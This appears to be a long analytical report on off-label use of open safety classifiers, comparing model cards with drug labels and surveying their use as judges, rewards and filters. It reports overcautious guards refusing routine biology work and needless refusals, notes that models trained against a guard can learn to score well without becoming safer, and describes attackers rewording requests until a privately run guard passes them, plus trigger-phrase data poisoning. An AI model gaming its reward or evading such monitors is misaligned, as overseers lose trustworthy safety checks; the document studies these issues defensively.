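# Off-label use of open safety classifiers, and what labels and other release controls can prevent

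## Open safety classifiers and the meaning of off-label use

Open safety classifiers are machine-learning models that sort text by safety and whose weights (numerical parameters) anyone can download. Most are guard models, which label a user's message, an AI system's answer or an AI agent's action as safe or unsafe. A smaller group, refusal classifiers, label only whether an answer is a refusal. Companies typically run a guard model alongside a chatbot to block harmful requests and answers. Because the weights are public, users also use these classifiers to score other models in evaluations, supply the reward signal in training, filter training data and supervise agents. The maker may never have tested the classifier for these uses.

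Medicine has long had a similar situation with off-label prescribing, in which a doctor prescribes a drug for a purpose the regulator has not approved. The United States has built approved labels, warnings, restricted distribution and reporting systems for side effects around this practice. Whether any of these could work for downloadable models depends first on what a guard model does and what "off-label" means in law.

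### From text to verdict

Meta built Llama Guard, released in December 2023, by training an ordinary language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on a single kind of task (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). The input has four parts: an instruction to judge either the user or the AI, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required output format. The model then generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, as a chatbot would. The first token is "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", the next line lists the codes of the violated categories.

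In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the AI suggests going to the zoo and stealing one. The classifier should output "safe" if instructed to assess the user, and "unsafe" followed by O3, the code for criminal planning, if instructed to assess the AI.

The language model behind a classifier assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability that the first token is "unsafe" serves as the classifier's score. Google's ShieldGemma works similarly. *RePolicy* (2026), a study of guards for AI agents, gets its verdicts by comparing the model's raw scores (logits) for the words "Yes" and "No". The standard conversion to a probability is p = 1 / (1 + e^−(yes − no)). With invented logits of 2.0 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No", p is about 0.82. An operator who blocks everything above 0.5 would block this message, but a threshold of 0.9 would let it through.

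That cut-off is the threshold, and whoever runs the model can move it. Sometimes the threshold depends on how the operator counts the model's verdicts. Qwen3Guard, a guard from Alibaba, has three verdicts, "Safe", "Controversial" and "Unsafe". Both *RePolicy* and *AdaGuard* (2026), a paper on guards with user-written rules, count "Controversial" as a violation. A more lenient operator could count it as safe with the same weights and would get different error rates.

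In the last step, the surrounding software decides what to do with the verdict. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes the simplest arrangement as hard gating, where the main model answers if the guard's verdict is safe and a fixed refusal replaces the answer otherwise. The paper recommends a softer version, in which the main model receives the verdict with an explanation and adjusts its answer. A false alarm blocks the whole answer under hard gating, but may only make it more cautious under the softer version.

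During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated category from the list and changed the correct label to "safe", so that the model would learn to consider only the categories listed. "Safe" therefore means only that the text violates no listed category, and text with an unlisted harm is labeled "safe" by design.

### Fixed lists, written policies and refusals

A fixed-taxonomy guard applies a list of harms that its maker chose. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), which tests guards in specialised fields, Llama Guard 2 outputs a safe or unsafe label and the violated categories, from a list that follows guidelines by the industry consortium MLCommons. The tiger conversation is a typical input and output for this type. Adding one's own rules to the prompt may not change how such a model behaves. *AdaGuard* reports that Qwen3Guard keeps its built-in categories even when its input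 contains a different policy.

A policy-conditioned classifier labels text according to rules the user writes and supplies at run time. Suppose a birdwatching forum forbids posts that reveal the nests of protected species. Given that rule and the post "the eagles are in the third oak past the car park", the classifier outputs "violation". A fixed-taxonomy guard would very likely pass the post, because ordinary lists of harms have no category for it. The main example of a policy-conditioned classifier is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in two sizes, 120 and 20 billion parameters. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, and *CourtGuard* (2026) notes that the reasoning and the final answer arrive in separate channels. The reasoning helps a moderator see why a post failed, but OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that it can contain hallucinated content, including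 language that does not reflect the policy in force.

These two types overlap. Llama Guard takes its list as part of the input, and Inan and colleagues reported success in applying it to new policies without retraining. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents a guard with a built-in list, ranging from drug crimes to malicious code, and an optional slot where users can redefine a category in plain language.

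OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is more flexible but slow and expensive enough to run that screening everything on a platform is difficult. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model where the subject is nuanced, where developers lack training examples, or where an explained label matters more than speed.

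Refusal classifiers detect whether an AI declined a request, while guard models judge whether messages are safe. Suppose a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, and the AI replies that it cannot help with killing. A refusal classifier should output "refusal", and a guard model should mark both messages safe. Neither label shows that the refusal was mistaken, and anyone who treats a high refusal rate as a high safety rate will give the AI credit for the mistake. WildGuard, one of the open guards in the *RePolicy* comparison, produces both kinds of label, so they are easy to mix up.

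### Recall, false alarms and the base rate

Recall is the share of harmful items that a classifier catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, which depends on the traffic, not the classifier. Lowering the threshold for flagging an item raises both recall and the false-positive rate.

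Precision depends on the other three. If r is recall, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate, then

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

The same classifier can be much less precise on a service where harmful messages are rarer. Of the 13,997 prompts that Meta's in-house team labelled for Llama Guard, 6,769 fell into a harm category, a base rate of about 48%. On data like Meta's, a hypothetical classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of 94%. On a service where one message in a hundred is harmful, 10,000 messages would include 100 harmful ones. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the classifier would catch 90 of those but also flag 495 of the 9,900 harmless messages, so its precision would drop to about 15%.

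Many papers report only an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which also depends on the base rate. For the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model, OpenAI reports F1 scores of 82.9% on a moderation test set from 2022 and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a set of real user queries to a chatbot. Neither figure gives the false-positive rate on a particular website.

An overall score can also hide categories with little test data. Only 89 of the prompts in Meta's data concerned suicide and self-harm, and the team set aside a random quarter of the data for evaluation, which leaves roughly 22 such prompts to test on. A counselling service that relied on the overall score would be relying mostly on results for questions about crime, by far the largest harm category.

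### How a drug label works

To sell a prescription drug in the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective for particular uses. Here too "safe" is relative, and in *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, a page for patients, the FDA explains it as a judgement that the benefits for a given use outweigh the risks. These requirements developed slowly. According to Bodie (2021) in *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*, a report for the US Congress, Congress outlawed false and misleading drug labels in 1906, required proof of safety in 1938 and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. The FDA now approves a drug's label along with the drug. The label includes approved uses, doses, contraindications, warnings, adverse reactions and use in specific populations.

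FDA regulates drugs and their manufacturers, while the states regulate clinicians. Except under a few special restrictions, a licensed physician may prescribe an approved drug for any purpose. Off-label prescribing is an ordinary part of medicine, and estimates of its share of office prescriptions range from 12% to 38%. It can involve a different disease, dose or way of giving the drug. Bodie adds different patients (children, when the trials enrolled adults) and longer treatment than anyone tested. Most of these have counterparts in classifiers, which can be used with a new task, threshold, input format or language.

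The restrictions apply to the manufacturer. If a firm spreads information about an unapproved use, FDA may conclude that the firm is promoting that use and treat the product as misbranded, as C&M Health Law's *FDA clarifies enforcement policy around communications of scientific information on unapproved uses* (2025) explains. In one case from Bodie's report, the state of Texas alleged that AstraZeneca had promoted Seroquel, an antipsychotic labeled for adults, for use in children, and the company settled in 2018.

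RAPS's *FDA finalizes long-awaited intended use rule*, a report from a professional society for regulatory staff, cites the FDA's position that a firm does not take on a new intended use solely because it knows that doctors prescribe its product off-label. The FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) explains how a firm can send doctors journal articles on unapproved uses without the mailing alone counting as evidence of a new intended use. The recommended disclosures include the product's approved uses, any contraindications, a copy of the current label and a statement that the FDA has not approved the use in the article. The guidance was not yet in force when it was published because the government's budget office still had to clear the paperwork.

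In software, a maker does not endorse the use of its safety classifier as a training reward just by learning from a forum that people use it that way. But if the maker publishes a tutorial on doing so, it has widened the intended use and ought to have test results for it.

Drug labels can also change in response to off-label use. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), FDA may require a warning about a use not included on the label if doctors commonly prescribe the drug for it and the use carries a significant risk. FDA may also require a statement that evidence is lacking for a common use when most of the evidence is against it. Both powers depend on someone knowing which uses are common.

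### Off-label, contraindicated, malicious

Off-label use is any use outside the maker's stated purpose, whether or not it is harmful. The same use can be off-label for one classifier and intended for another. *ExpGuard* lists two classifiers that came out of HarmBench, a framework for evaluating models. They are meant for judging test results, but that use would be off-label for a guard whose maker intended it only to screen live chat.

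A contraindication is narrower than an off-label use. The federal regulation reserves the word for situations in which the risk "clearly outweighs any possible therapeutic benefit", and it counts only known hazards, not theoretical ones. If the manufacturer knows of none, the contraindications section must read "None". Aycock's *The Risk of Using a Device Off-Label Versus Contraindicated* says that the risks of contraindicated use are known, while those of off-label use are not. Aycock, who works for a device maker, calls contraindicated use a firm boundary, but the law is looser for doctors. Pharmacist's Letter's *Whether it's legal to prescribe against a contraindication* advises that such a prescription is legal but can increase liability.

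OpenAI states that it does not intend the gpt-oss-safeguard models as chatbots, so running one as a chatbot is off-label. Since the weights are open and somebody might do it anyway, the company tested that use. On its standard test for disallowed content, both models generally scored within one to three points of the ordinary gpt-oss models. A harder test showed some larger gaps. On conversations about suicidal intent, the 120-billion-parameter model gave acceptable answers 86% of the time, against 95% for the ordinary model of the same size. This testing is a useful precedent, and it was easier than the clinical trial a drug company would need to learn as much about an unapproved use.

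The same report contains something close to a contraindication. In one test, a system message forbids the model to output "access granted" unless a secret condition holds, and the user tries to trick it into doing so. The 20-billion-parameter safeguard model resisted 51% of the time, and the ordinary gpt-oss-20b resisted 64% of the time. An operator who put the safeguard model in that role would be acting against this evidence, since the ordinary model is the same size, did better on the test and is free to download. OpenAI doesn't call this a contraindication, and its advice against chat use doesn't distinguish this case from milder ones.

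Malicious misuse is defined by the user's purpose. An attacker can download a guard, run it privately and reword a dangerous request until the guard classifies it as "safe", then send that version to a service that uses the same guard. A use can also fit the technical description and still be malicious, as when a censor gives a policy-conditioned classifier a rule against criticising the government. Advice on a label can help users who don't know better, who account for much off-label and contraindicated use, but it does little to stop the censor or the attacker.

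### Proposals for drug-style labels

Model cards, the documents that makers publish with their models, already borrow from product labelling, though not mainly from drug labels. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed a document of one or two pages with sections on intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the out-of-scope section. They hoped model cards would reduce the use of models in unsuitable settings.

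In a commentary on AI in health care, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University draw directly on the drug label. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Ghassemi argues that a label should clearly state the time, place and manner of a model's intended use. Time and place matter because a model trained on one hospital's records from before Covid-19 may do worse elsewhere or later. For flexible generative models, she thinks the label should also list approved and unapproved uses. For example, a developer may have tested a model for turning clinical notes into billing codes. She says people shouldn't use that model to decide who gets referred to a specialist, "even though they could". She also expects developers to choose their data more carefully if they know they will have to disclose it. Developers and deployers would write the first version of the label, and health agencies could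 check its claims before deployment.

For *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, interviewed 20 experts on whether FDA-style oversight would suit foundation models, the large general-purpose systems such as GPT-4. The report recommends mandatory documentation, but its main proposal is to require approval before release, with the burden of proof on the developer, and monitoring afterwards. The institute concedes that its analogy is imperfect because medical devices are not general-purpose and the FDA mostly assesses safety and effectiveness in narrow contexts.

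Even in medicine, which has a regulator, the rules for off-label use of AI are unsettled. In *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, Davis doubts that nonbinding guidance is the right tool and calls for formal federal rules combined with state and private regulation.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

The phrase "off-label" lends model cards some authority they haven't earned, because no regulator approves them. FDA requires substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies for nearly every use on a drug label, so the label shows which uses an outside body has examined. Disclosure in a model card is voluntary, and Mitchell and colleagues let the use cases be "as broadly or narrowly defined as the developers intend", so a card covers only what its developer chose to write down.

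No licensed professional has to supervise the use of an open safety classifier. The FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) explains that drug labels address health care practitioners because the law requires a licensed practitioner's supervision. Off-label prescribing is tolerated largely because these practitioners are trained and can be sued or disciplined by a licensing board. Anyone can download a guard model, and the people affected by its errors, such as a user whose harmless question gets blocked, usually don't know which model was responsible.

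People can also alter a model's weights and pass them on. A drug manufacturer must inform FDA, and usually get its permission, before altering the dosage, packaging or labelling. Open models are often released so that others can alter them. Inan and colleagues invited researchers to adapt Llama Guard, and *ExpGuard* lists one such adaptation, Aegis-Guard, which another team fine-tuned in "Defensive" and "Permissive" versions. Llama Guard's test results don't automatically hold for either version. Open models also can't be recalled as products can. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers and hosting sites to withdraw models that prove harmful, but taking a file off a website doesn't affect the copies people already have.

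The last difference applies only to policy-conditioned classifiers, whose label is very broad. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for classifying content against a provided policy, which can be any rule someone writes. The published evidence is much narrower. OpenAI tested the models on several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger model scored 46.3%, which means it made at least one mistake on more than half of the items, although it did better than gpt-5-thinking, a much stronger general model at the time, which scored 43.2%. OpenAI also tested the models in 14 languages, but on general knowledge questions in a chat setting, and it notes that the results do not directly measure classification under a policy. A moderator who applies a policy on medical rumours to posts in Yoruba is therefore within the intended use, but has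 almost no published evidence that the classifier works for that task.

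## What model cards allow and what users do

Makers describe the intended uses of their classifiers differently. The Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for WildGuard* lists two: content moderation, and measuring how often a model refuses, for instance on XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the download page for the larger of the two gpt-oss-safeguard models, reserves the model for "safety use cases" under a policy the user supplies. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a moderator for text and images that can also apply a custom policy. Nous Research's *Minos Refusal Classifier* describes Minos, a small model that detects refusals in question-and-answer pairs. Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* is the card for Shieldstral, the newest of the five, a policy-conditioned classifier for text and images.

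| Release | Stated use | Excluded use | Languages | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, AI2 | Moderating requests and answers; measuring refusals | None listed | English | Apache 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI | Classifying text under the user's own safety policy | Chat; applications other than safety; showing the raw reasoning to general users | Not in the card's text | Apache 2.0, plus a usage policy |
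| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, NVIDIA | Judging prompts, images and answers, with a custom policy if needed | None listed, but Google's prohibited-use policy for the base model applies | 12 | OpenMDW 1.1 and Google's Gemma terms |
| Minos, Nous Research | Detecting refusals, for example to keep them out of synthetic data | None listed | Not in the card's text | Not in the card's text |
| Shieldstral, Mistral AI | Moderating prompts and answers; classifying refusals; "And more…" | Infringing other people's rights | 12 | Apache 2.0 |

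OpenAI comes closest to ruling out a use, but a user could miss it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) states that the models are not for chat, while the download page only recommends the ordinary gpt-oss models for "other applications". The boilerplate code at the top of that page, which the hosting site Hugging Face generates for each model, sends the classifier the questions "Who are you?" and "What is the capital of France?", so anyone who pastes it in starts with an off-label use.

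The licence for the OpenAI models does not restrict what they can be used for. When OpenAI released them, it invited anyone to "use, modify, and deploy them freely", so a use can be off-label and still fully licensed. WildGuard has the same licence, but users are asked to agree on the download form to use it for research purposes, which is hard to reconcile with a model card that recommends it for moderation.

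Language is the easiest limit to check. Running WildGuard on a Spanish forum, for example, is clearly off-label. But a listed language doesn't guarantee much. NVIDIA lists Thai and Hindi among the 12 languages for Nemotron 3.5, but it discloses that people wrote the prompts in its training data only in English and that Google Translate produced the versions in other languages. Moderating a Thai forum with this model is still within its intended use.

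Some limits concern how a classifier is used. In the model card for Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, an older related model, NVIDIA warns that the classifier should be part of a broader moderation system and not the "sole decision-maker". Hard gating, where the guard's verdict alone determines whether an answer goes out, would seem to go against that warning. Yet in the same card NVIDIA recommends the model as a guardrail that filters prompts and answers, which many readers would take to mean hard gating.

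### Cards that exclude almost nothing

Shieldstral answers a yes/no question about a document. Mistral's examples ask whether a text promotes violence, but a user could as easily ask whether a review mentions breakfast. The model card narrows the intended use a little by calling Shieldstral a safety classifier for moderation, but its list of uses ends with "And more…". Mistral AI has a reasonable motive for leaving the list open, since definitions of safety differ between applications, so no single list of harms is correct and users should write their own. As a result, though, few uses are clearly off-label.

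OpenAI's phrase "safety use cases" is firmer, so some uses fall outside it. Analytics Vidhya's *What is gpt-oss-safeguard?* (2025), a tutorial from the month of release, tests a policy for detecting animal names on the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", and the classifier labels it correctly. This use is off-label but harmless, and a cheaper model would do. Digital Watch's *OpenAI unveils new gpt-oss-safeguard models for adaptive content safety* tells readers that the models can also support tasks unrelated to safety, such as custom content labelling. OpenAI's card recommends other models for such tasks. A drug company that promoted its own product for off-label uses would risk a charge of misbranding, but a news site can make a model's label seem broader without the maker's involvement.

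Intended uses also change between versions. In March, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* (2026) described a moderator with the "specific purpose" of judging whether inputs and responses are safe. The June card for version 3.5 adds applications that require custom policies, so enforcing a film studio's house rules, which was off-label for the March model, is now an intended use. The change came with new training and some evidence, since NVIDIA reports scores on user-written policies for film production, book publishing and a public prosecutor, among others.

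Mistral reports results for the three uses that Shieldstral's card names, but no separate results for the other uses it covers with "And more…". With a card like this, it is more useful to ask whether anyone has tested a given kind of rule than whether the label covers the use.

### Judges, rewards and filters

Researchers use guards to score other models so often that *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) treats red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) and evaluation as established uses alongside filtering. A recent example is *Which Words a Model Fears* (November 2026), a paper on the words that set off refusals. The researchers read two fields from the output of the guard GuardReasoner-8B, one for refusals and one for harmful answers. They also made the kind of check a careful off-label user would make, comparing seven instruments on 2,250 answers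 that people had labelled for refusal. GuardReasoner agreed with the human label 95.1% of the time, more than any of the others, while two human annotators agreed with each other 97.9% of the time.

Using safety classifiers to score research results may be partly on-label. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (May 2026) uses the votes of three guards to decide whether an answer is harmful, and WildGuard alone to decide whether it is a refusal. AI2 recommends WildGuard for counting refusals, but the model card does not list scoring a new training method for harmful answers. The task is the same as in moderation, but a consistent bias in the judge shifts every score in the paper, whereas a moderation mistake affects one message. A further complication is that three of the six test sets come from WildGuardMix, which also supplied WildGuard's training data.

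*GR-SAP* (March 2026), a paper on keeping models safe during fine-tuning, compares WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 as judges before choosing WildGuard. On one dataset, both classifiers ranked four models in the same order, but WildGuard flagged 19.7% of answers from Mistral's model as harmful, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 16.1%. Either classifier would therefore do for ranking those models by safety, but if a client had been promised a rate under 17%, Mistral's model would meet that limit only when judged by Llama Guard 3.

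Guards also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries out answers and shifts towards those that score well. *ThinkSafe* (2026), from January, takes the probabilities that a guard assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe" and computes

reward = p(safe) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe)).

With invented probabilities of 0.72 for "safe" and 0.18 for "unsafe", the reward is 0.8. The researchers then combine it with a smaller check on the answer's format. A filter that lets through everything above 0.5 treats answers scored 0.6 and 0.9 alike. In training, however, the reward is 50% higher for the second answer, which pushes the model toward higher scores whether they reflect safety or a quirk of the guard.

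*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (February 2026) uses Qwen3Guard to supply two rewards, one for safety and one for compliance. A safe answer to a harmful prompt earns 1.5 points. On merely sensitive prompts, a safe answer earns 0.5, and an answer that complies earns another 1.0. The scheme is meant to discourage needless refusals, but if the two parts are simply added, an unsafe answer that complies with a sensitive request earns more (1.0) than a safe refusal (0.5).

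Using Qwen3Guard to reward a model during safety training is hardly off-label, since *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the same use. The evaluation used other models because a model can learn to score well with the guard that rewards it without becoming safer. WildGuard and a large general model judged whether the answers were safe, and WildGuard also counted refusals. Users who train with Qwen3Guard but don't evaluate with a separate judge omit this precaution.

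Filtering training data looks closest to moderation because the classifier again sorts texts into two groups, but the groups can serve other purposes. *Safety for Whom?* (September 2026) describes a set of harmless training prompts written to sound dangerous, with 18 types such as satire, fictional characters and political metaphors. WildGuard removes any generated prompt that it judges to be harmful. The set is meant to correct models that react to alarming words, so when WildGuard removes a harmless prompt because of such words, the set loses one of its more useful examples.

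*The Safety Reminder* (2025) used Llama Guard 3 to keep harmful answers rather than remove them. The researchers needed harmful answers to train a defence for models that read images, and got them from a weakly aligned model that sometimes refused. Filtering with Llama Guard 3 left 227 examples. For a platform, the main concern is harmful items that the guard misses. In this dataset, a miss loses one example, while a false alarm adds a harmless answer labelled as harmful, so the same threshold is unlikely to suit both uses.

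Developers sometimes make data filtering an intended use of a classifier. NVIDIA's *classifiers.aegis*, part of the documentation for its data-curation software, lists Aegis, the Llama Guard adaptation, among the software's tools. Filtering is therefore an intended use of NVIDIA's version, whether or not Meta intended it for the original.

Public evidence of off-label use is thinnest for agents. The *RePolicy* comparison used WildGuard to check agents in a laboratory test, although AI2 built it to judge conversations. Outside the laboratory, the wiki page *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* lists "agent-loop safety" among the uses of NVIDIA's March release, but NVIDIA's own description mentions only prompts, images and responses. That single phrase is weak evidence that anyone runs the model that way.

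### Derived classifiers and borrowed features

When someone publishes an altered classifier, the new model card doesn't have to repeat the original's intended use. Mistral released Shieldstral on 5 August (SiliconANGLE, *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models*, 2026). A user, Metabaron6, has since published compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. Their card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B GGUF*, includes ready-made prompts for using the model to filter web requests, detect leaked card numbers, check financial advisers' compliance, tag corporate scandals and check password strength.

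"And more…" arguably covers all of these, but some of the details could cause problems. Metabaron6 tells users to copy the exact field names from the model's training, then calls one field "Instruction" where Mistral calls it "Instruct". This may make no difference, but nobody has published a test. In the password prompt, "yes" means that the password is highly secure, but in Mistral's sample code it means that the content is unsafe, so a developer who combined the two would flag strong passwords and pass weak ones.

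A WildGuard derivative departs less from the original purpose. Rinat1234, in *rt-antigravity-wildguard-v1*, describes fine-tuning WildGuard on about 25,000 examples, a mix of attack prompts it had missed and AI2's own data. The card lists two uses for the model, as one of several guards in a red-teaming pipeline and as a drop-in replacement for WildGuard where the original was too lenient. Since the input and output formats are the same, a team could swap it in, change nothing else and still report "WildGuard" scores. The card has no test results, so users can't tell whether training the model to catch the missed attacks disturbed the unrelated refusal label.

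NVIDIA's *NemoCurator Instruction Data Guard* (14 January 2025) detects poisoned training data. In a typical attack, someone slips examples into a dataset that teach a model to misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appears. The tool detects such examples from the internal activity of the safety classifier Aegis and discards the classifier's verdict.

In NVIDIA's sample code, the user joins an instruction, any extra input and the response into one text and has Aegis generate a single token from it. The program ignores that token and takes the 4,096 numbers that represent the end of the text in the model's last layer. It feeds them to a separate four-layer network, which NVIDIA trained on examples of poisoned and clean data. That network outputs a score between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 goes to a person for review. A question about the lifespan of golden retrievers, with a correct answer,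 scores about 0.0008.

No label on Llama Guard could sensibly have anticipated this use of an adapted version. The use has an obvious benefit, and NVIDIA gave it its own card and test criterion, which requires a useful catch rate while correctly passing, for example, 95% of clean records. Even at that rate, 750 records from a clean dataset of 15,000 would be wrongly sent to the reviewer.

### One refusal, three purposes

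Refusal classifiers make the weakness of purpose labels easiest to see, because several makers offer nearly the same function for different ends.

*Model Card for distilroberta-base-rejection-v1* (2024), from the security company ProtectAI, describes a classifier that reads an AI's answer and outputs 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The company's LLM Guard software treats a refusal as a sign that something may be wrong with the prompt. Nous Research built Minos to keep refusals out of its synthetic training data, where they count as defects. Someone using WildGuard to measure needless refusals counts a refusal against the model if the request was harmless.

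If a nurse asks an assistant how much insulin would be lethal and the assistant replies, "I can't help with that," all three classifiers should detect a refusal. The security team then gets an alert about the nurse, the data team deletes the exchange, and the evaluator records a needless refusal. If the request had been for bomb-making instructions, the alert would be justified and the evaluator would count the refusal in the model's favour, but the data team would still delete the exchange. The Minos card gives a similar example, a refusal to explain how to build a bomb, which the classifier detects with 98.5% confidence.

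The same company can want a model to refuse some requests and not others. Nous Research's *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (August 2025) includes RefusalBench, a test with 166 prompts in 32 categories that often lead to refusals. Models generally score higher by refusing less, but in three categories (harm to minors, human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm) the researchers reversed the scoring so that refusals earn points. They used a general model, Claude Sonnet 4, to identify refusals. Anyone using Minos for such a test would also have to decide, for each category, whether refusals should earn points.

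Users easily repurpose these classifiers. *C-ΔΘ*, a February 2026 paper on making models refuse only selected requests, uses ProtectAI's security classifier as an evaluation judge. If the classifier detects a refusal, that result is final. Otherwise, a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the exchange and can still label it a refusal. The second model catches refusals that the classifier misses, but it never corrects the classifier's false alarms. The accuracy, precision and recall on ProtectAI's card imply that about 12% of its test answers were refusals and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 1% of the rest. At that rate, a model that answered 1,000 questions without refusing any would be recorded as refusing about ten, before counting the second model's errors.

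Refusal detectors differ slightly in what they count as a refusal. Nous Research includes any answer in which the assistant declines for reasons of safety, ethics or capability, such as "I can't open attachments". ProtectAI aims to detect refusals of prompts that fail content moderation. *Which Words a Model Fears* uses a general model with written instructions as its main judge. That judge counts any answer in which the assistant says it can't or won't comply, even if it then complies, but not a lecture that avoids the question without saying so. Two teams could therefore report different refusal rates for the same answers without either making an error.

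A label could usefully define "refusal" and "non-refusal", because a user can compare the definitions with the classifier's output. A statement of purpose is much harder for an outsider to check. The output is one of those two classes and a confidence score, and it looks the same in a security log, a data-cleaning script and a benchmark. An outsider can only tell the purpose from what the surrounding software does with the output, which the maker of a downloaded model never sees. People who want to remove refusals from models can also use these classifiers.

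In the model card for *Chat Refusal Classifier*, agentlans describes a small English model for detecting refusals in evaluation pipelines and warns that it is "not suitable for content moderation" or unsupervised live use. The developer trained it on a different base model from Minos and tried it on ten examples adapted from the Minos card. The warning is more specific than anything on the Minos card, and an honest reader could follow it. But if someone ran the classifier on live chats anyway, its outputs would not reveal the misuse.

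### What the traces leave out

Nearly all the examples above come from research papers and public model pages, because researchers have to describe their methods and companies don't. Judging, training and filtering are therefore the best documented off-label uses, but they may not be the most common. A bank that ran Shieldstral on its advisers' messages would have no reason to announce it. According to Mistral AI's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, the company offers no hosted version, so every user runs the model elsewhere and Mistral can't learn about such uses from its own servers.

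Hugging Face's download counts measure file requests, not users. The site displayed monthly figures of 7,444 for Nemotron 3.5, 5,595 for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, 1,448 for Minos, 166 for Shieldstral, 26 for Instruction Data Guard and 2 for the WildGuard derivative. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files, usually a small configuration file, including HEAD requests, which retrieve information about a file without downloading it. A server that checks for updates each time it restarts can therefore add to the count all month, while a company that downloaded the model once and copied it to a thousand machines may add only one.

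A listing for Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, a small classifier for attacks hidden in prompts, showed 4,494,080 downloads and 399 likes. Likes are a poor measure too, since few people bother to leave them, but automated systems probably account for much of a gap this large. In the forum discussion *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users report that all-time counts fell from one day to the next and advise treating the drops as revisions.

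Publishers can pay for better data through Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, which offers logs showing the time of each request, the country, the software used and a scrambled identifier for the user or address. A publisher could use these to estimate the number of distinct downloaders, but the logs don't record the purpose of a download. In James's *Analytics for model downloads*, a publisher with a million downloads asks the site for help because "I have no way of answering" when people want to know how others use the model.

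Researchers can estimate how much prescribing is off-label because they can compare the drug with the patient's diagnosis. Open classifiers have no comparable record of what each deployment is for, and no reliable count of deployments. The public examples establish that each of these uses exists, but not how common it is. The evidence is weakest for the agent case.

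## Experiments on classifiers filtering content they were not built for

Anyone can download an open classifier and test how well it performs in an off-label use. Researchers have tested these classifiers on laboratory biology, the actions of AI agents and languages missing from the training data, and OpenAI has tested gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot. The results are mostly poor, though some of the worst figures depend on what the testers showed the model and what they counted as harmful.

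### Pathogens and routine biology

In August 2026, a few days after Mistral released Shieldstral, the biology software company LatchBio published *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, which tests six open guards on 33 threats and 40 routine research tasks in biology. The threats include disguised pathogen genomes and attempts to get past the checks that companies run before they synthesise DNA. The guards can't open files, so LatchBio pasted the genome records and tables into the prompt. It ran each guard three times on each task and used the majority result. The two policy-conditioned guards, Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard, received a biosecurity policy, while the other four applied their own categories.

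Llama Guard 4, from Meta, caught the most threats, 76% of the 33, but it also refused 55% of the 40 routine tasks. Those rates work out to about 43 correct answers out of 73, the best result of the six guards. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 8 threats and refused 11 routine tasks, so it got 37 right. A program that accepted everything would get 40 right, about three fewer than Llama Guard 4.

A plain count of correct answers slightly understates Llama Guard 4's performance, because missing a weapons request is worse than refusing a student. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of threats caught and the share of routine tasks accepted, is 50% for the program that accepts everything, about 60% for Llama Guard 4 and 48% for gpt-oss-safeguard. But the sample has only 33 threats, so the 95% confidence interval for Llama Guard 4's catch rate is wide, from about 59% to 87%.

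Shieldstral did worse than guessing at telling threats from routine tasks. It gives each text a score, and the user picks the threshold. It scored a randomly chosen threat higher than a randomly chosen routine task only 41% of the time. Changing the threshold can't fix that ranking, and LatchBio found no threshold at which Shieldstral got more than 40 tasks right. It gave its highest score to a routine request for a toolkit to engineer *Salmonella* genomes.

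The guards seem to have reacted to alarming names. Five of the six blocked the *Salmonella* toolkit, a gene drive against malaria and a study of how a meningitis virus binds to cells, and four blocked a diagnostic test for Ebola. Qwen3Guard labelled the malaria gene drive "Sexual Content". Llama Guard 4 applied its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times to legitimate research and 3 times to real threats (apparently counting each of the three runs separately). It labelled most of the threats it caught as code interpreter abuse, probably because the requests contained scripts or sequence files. If so, the 76% might not hold for threats written in ordinary prose.

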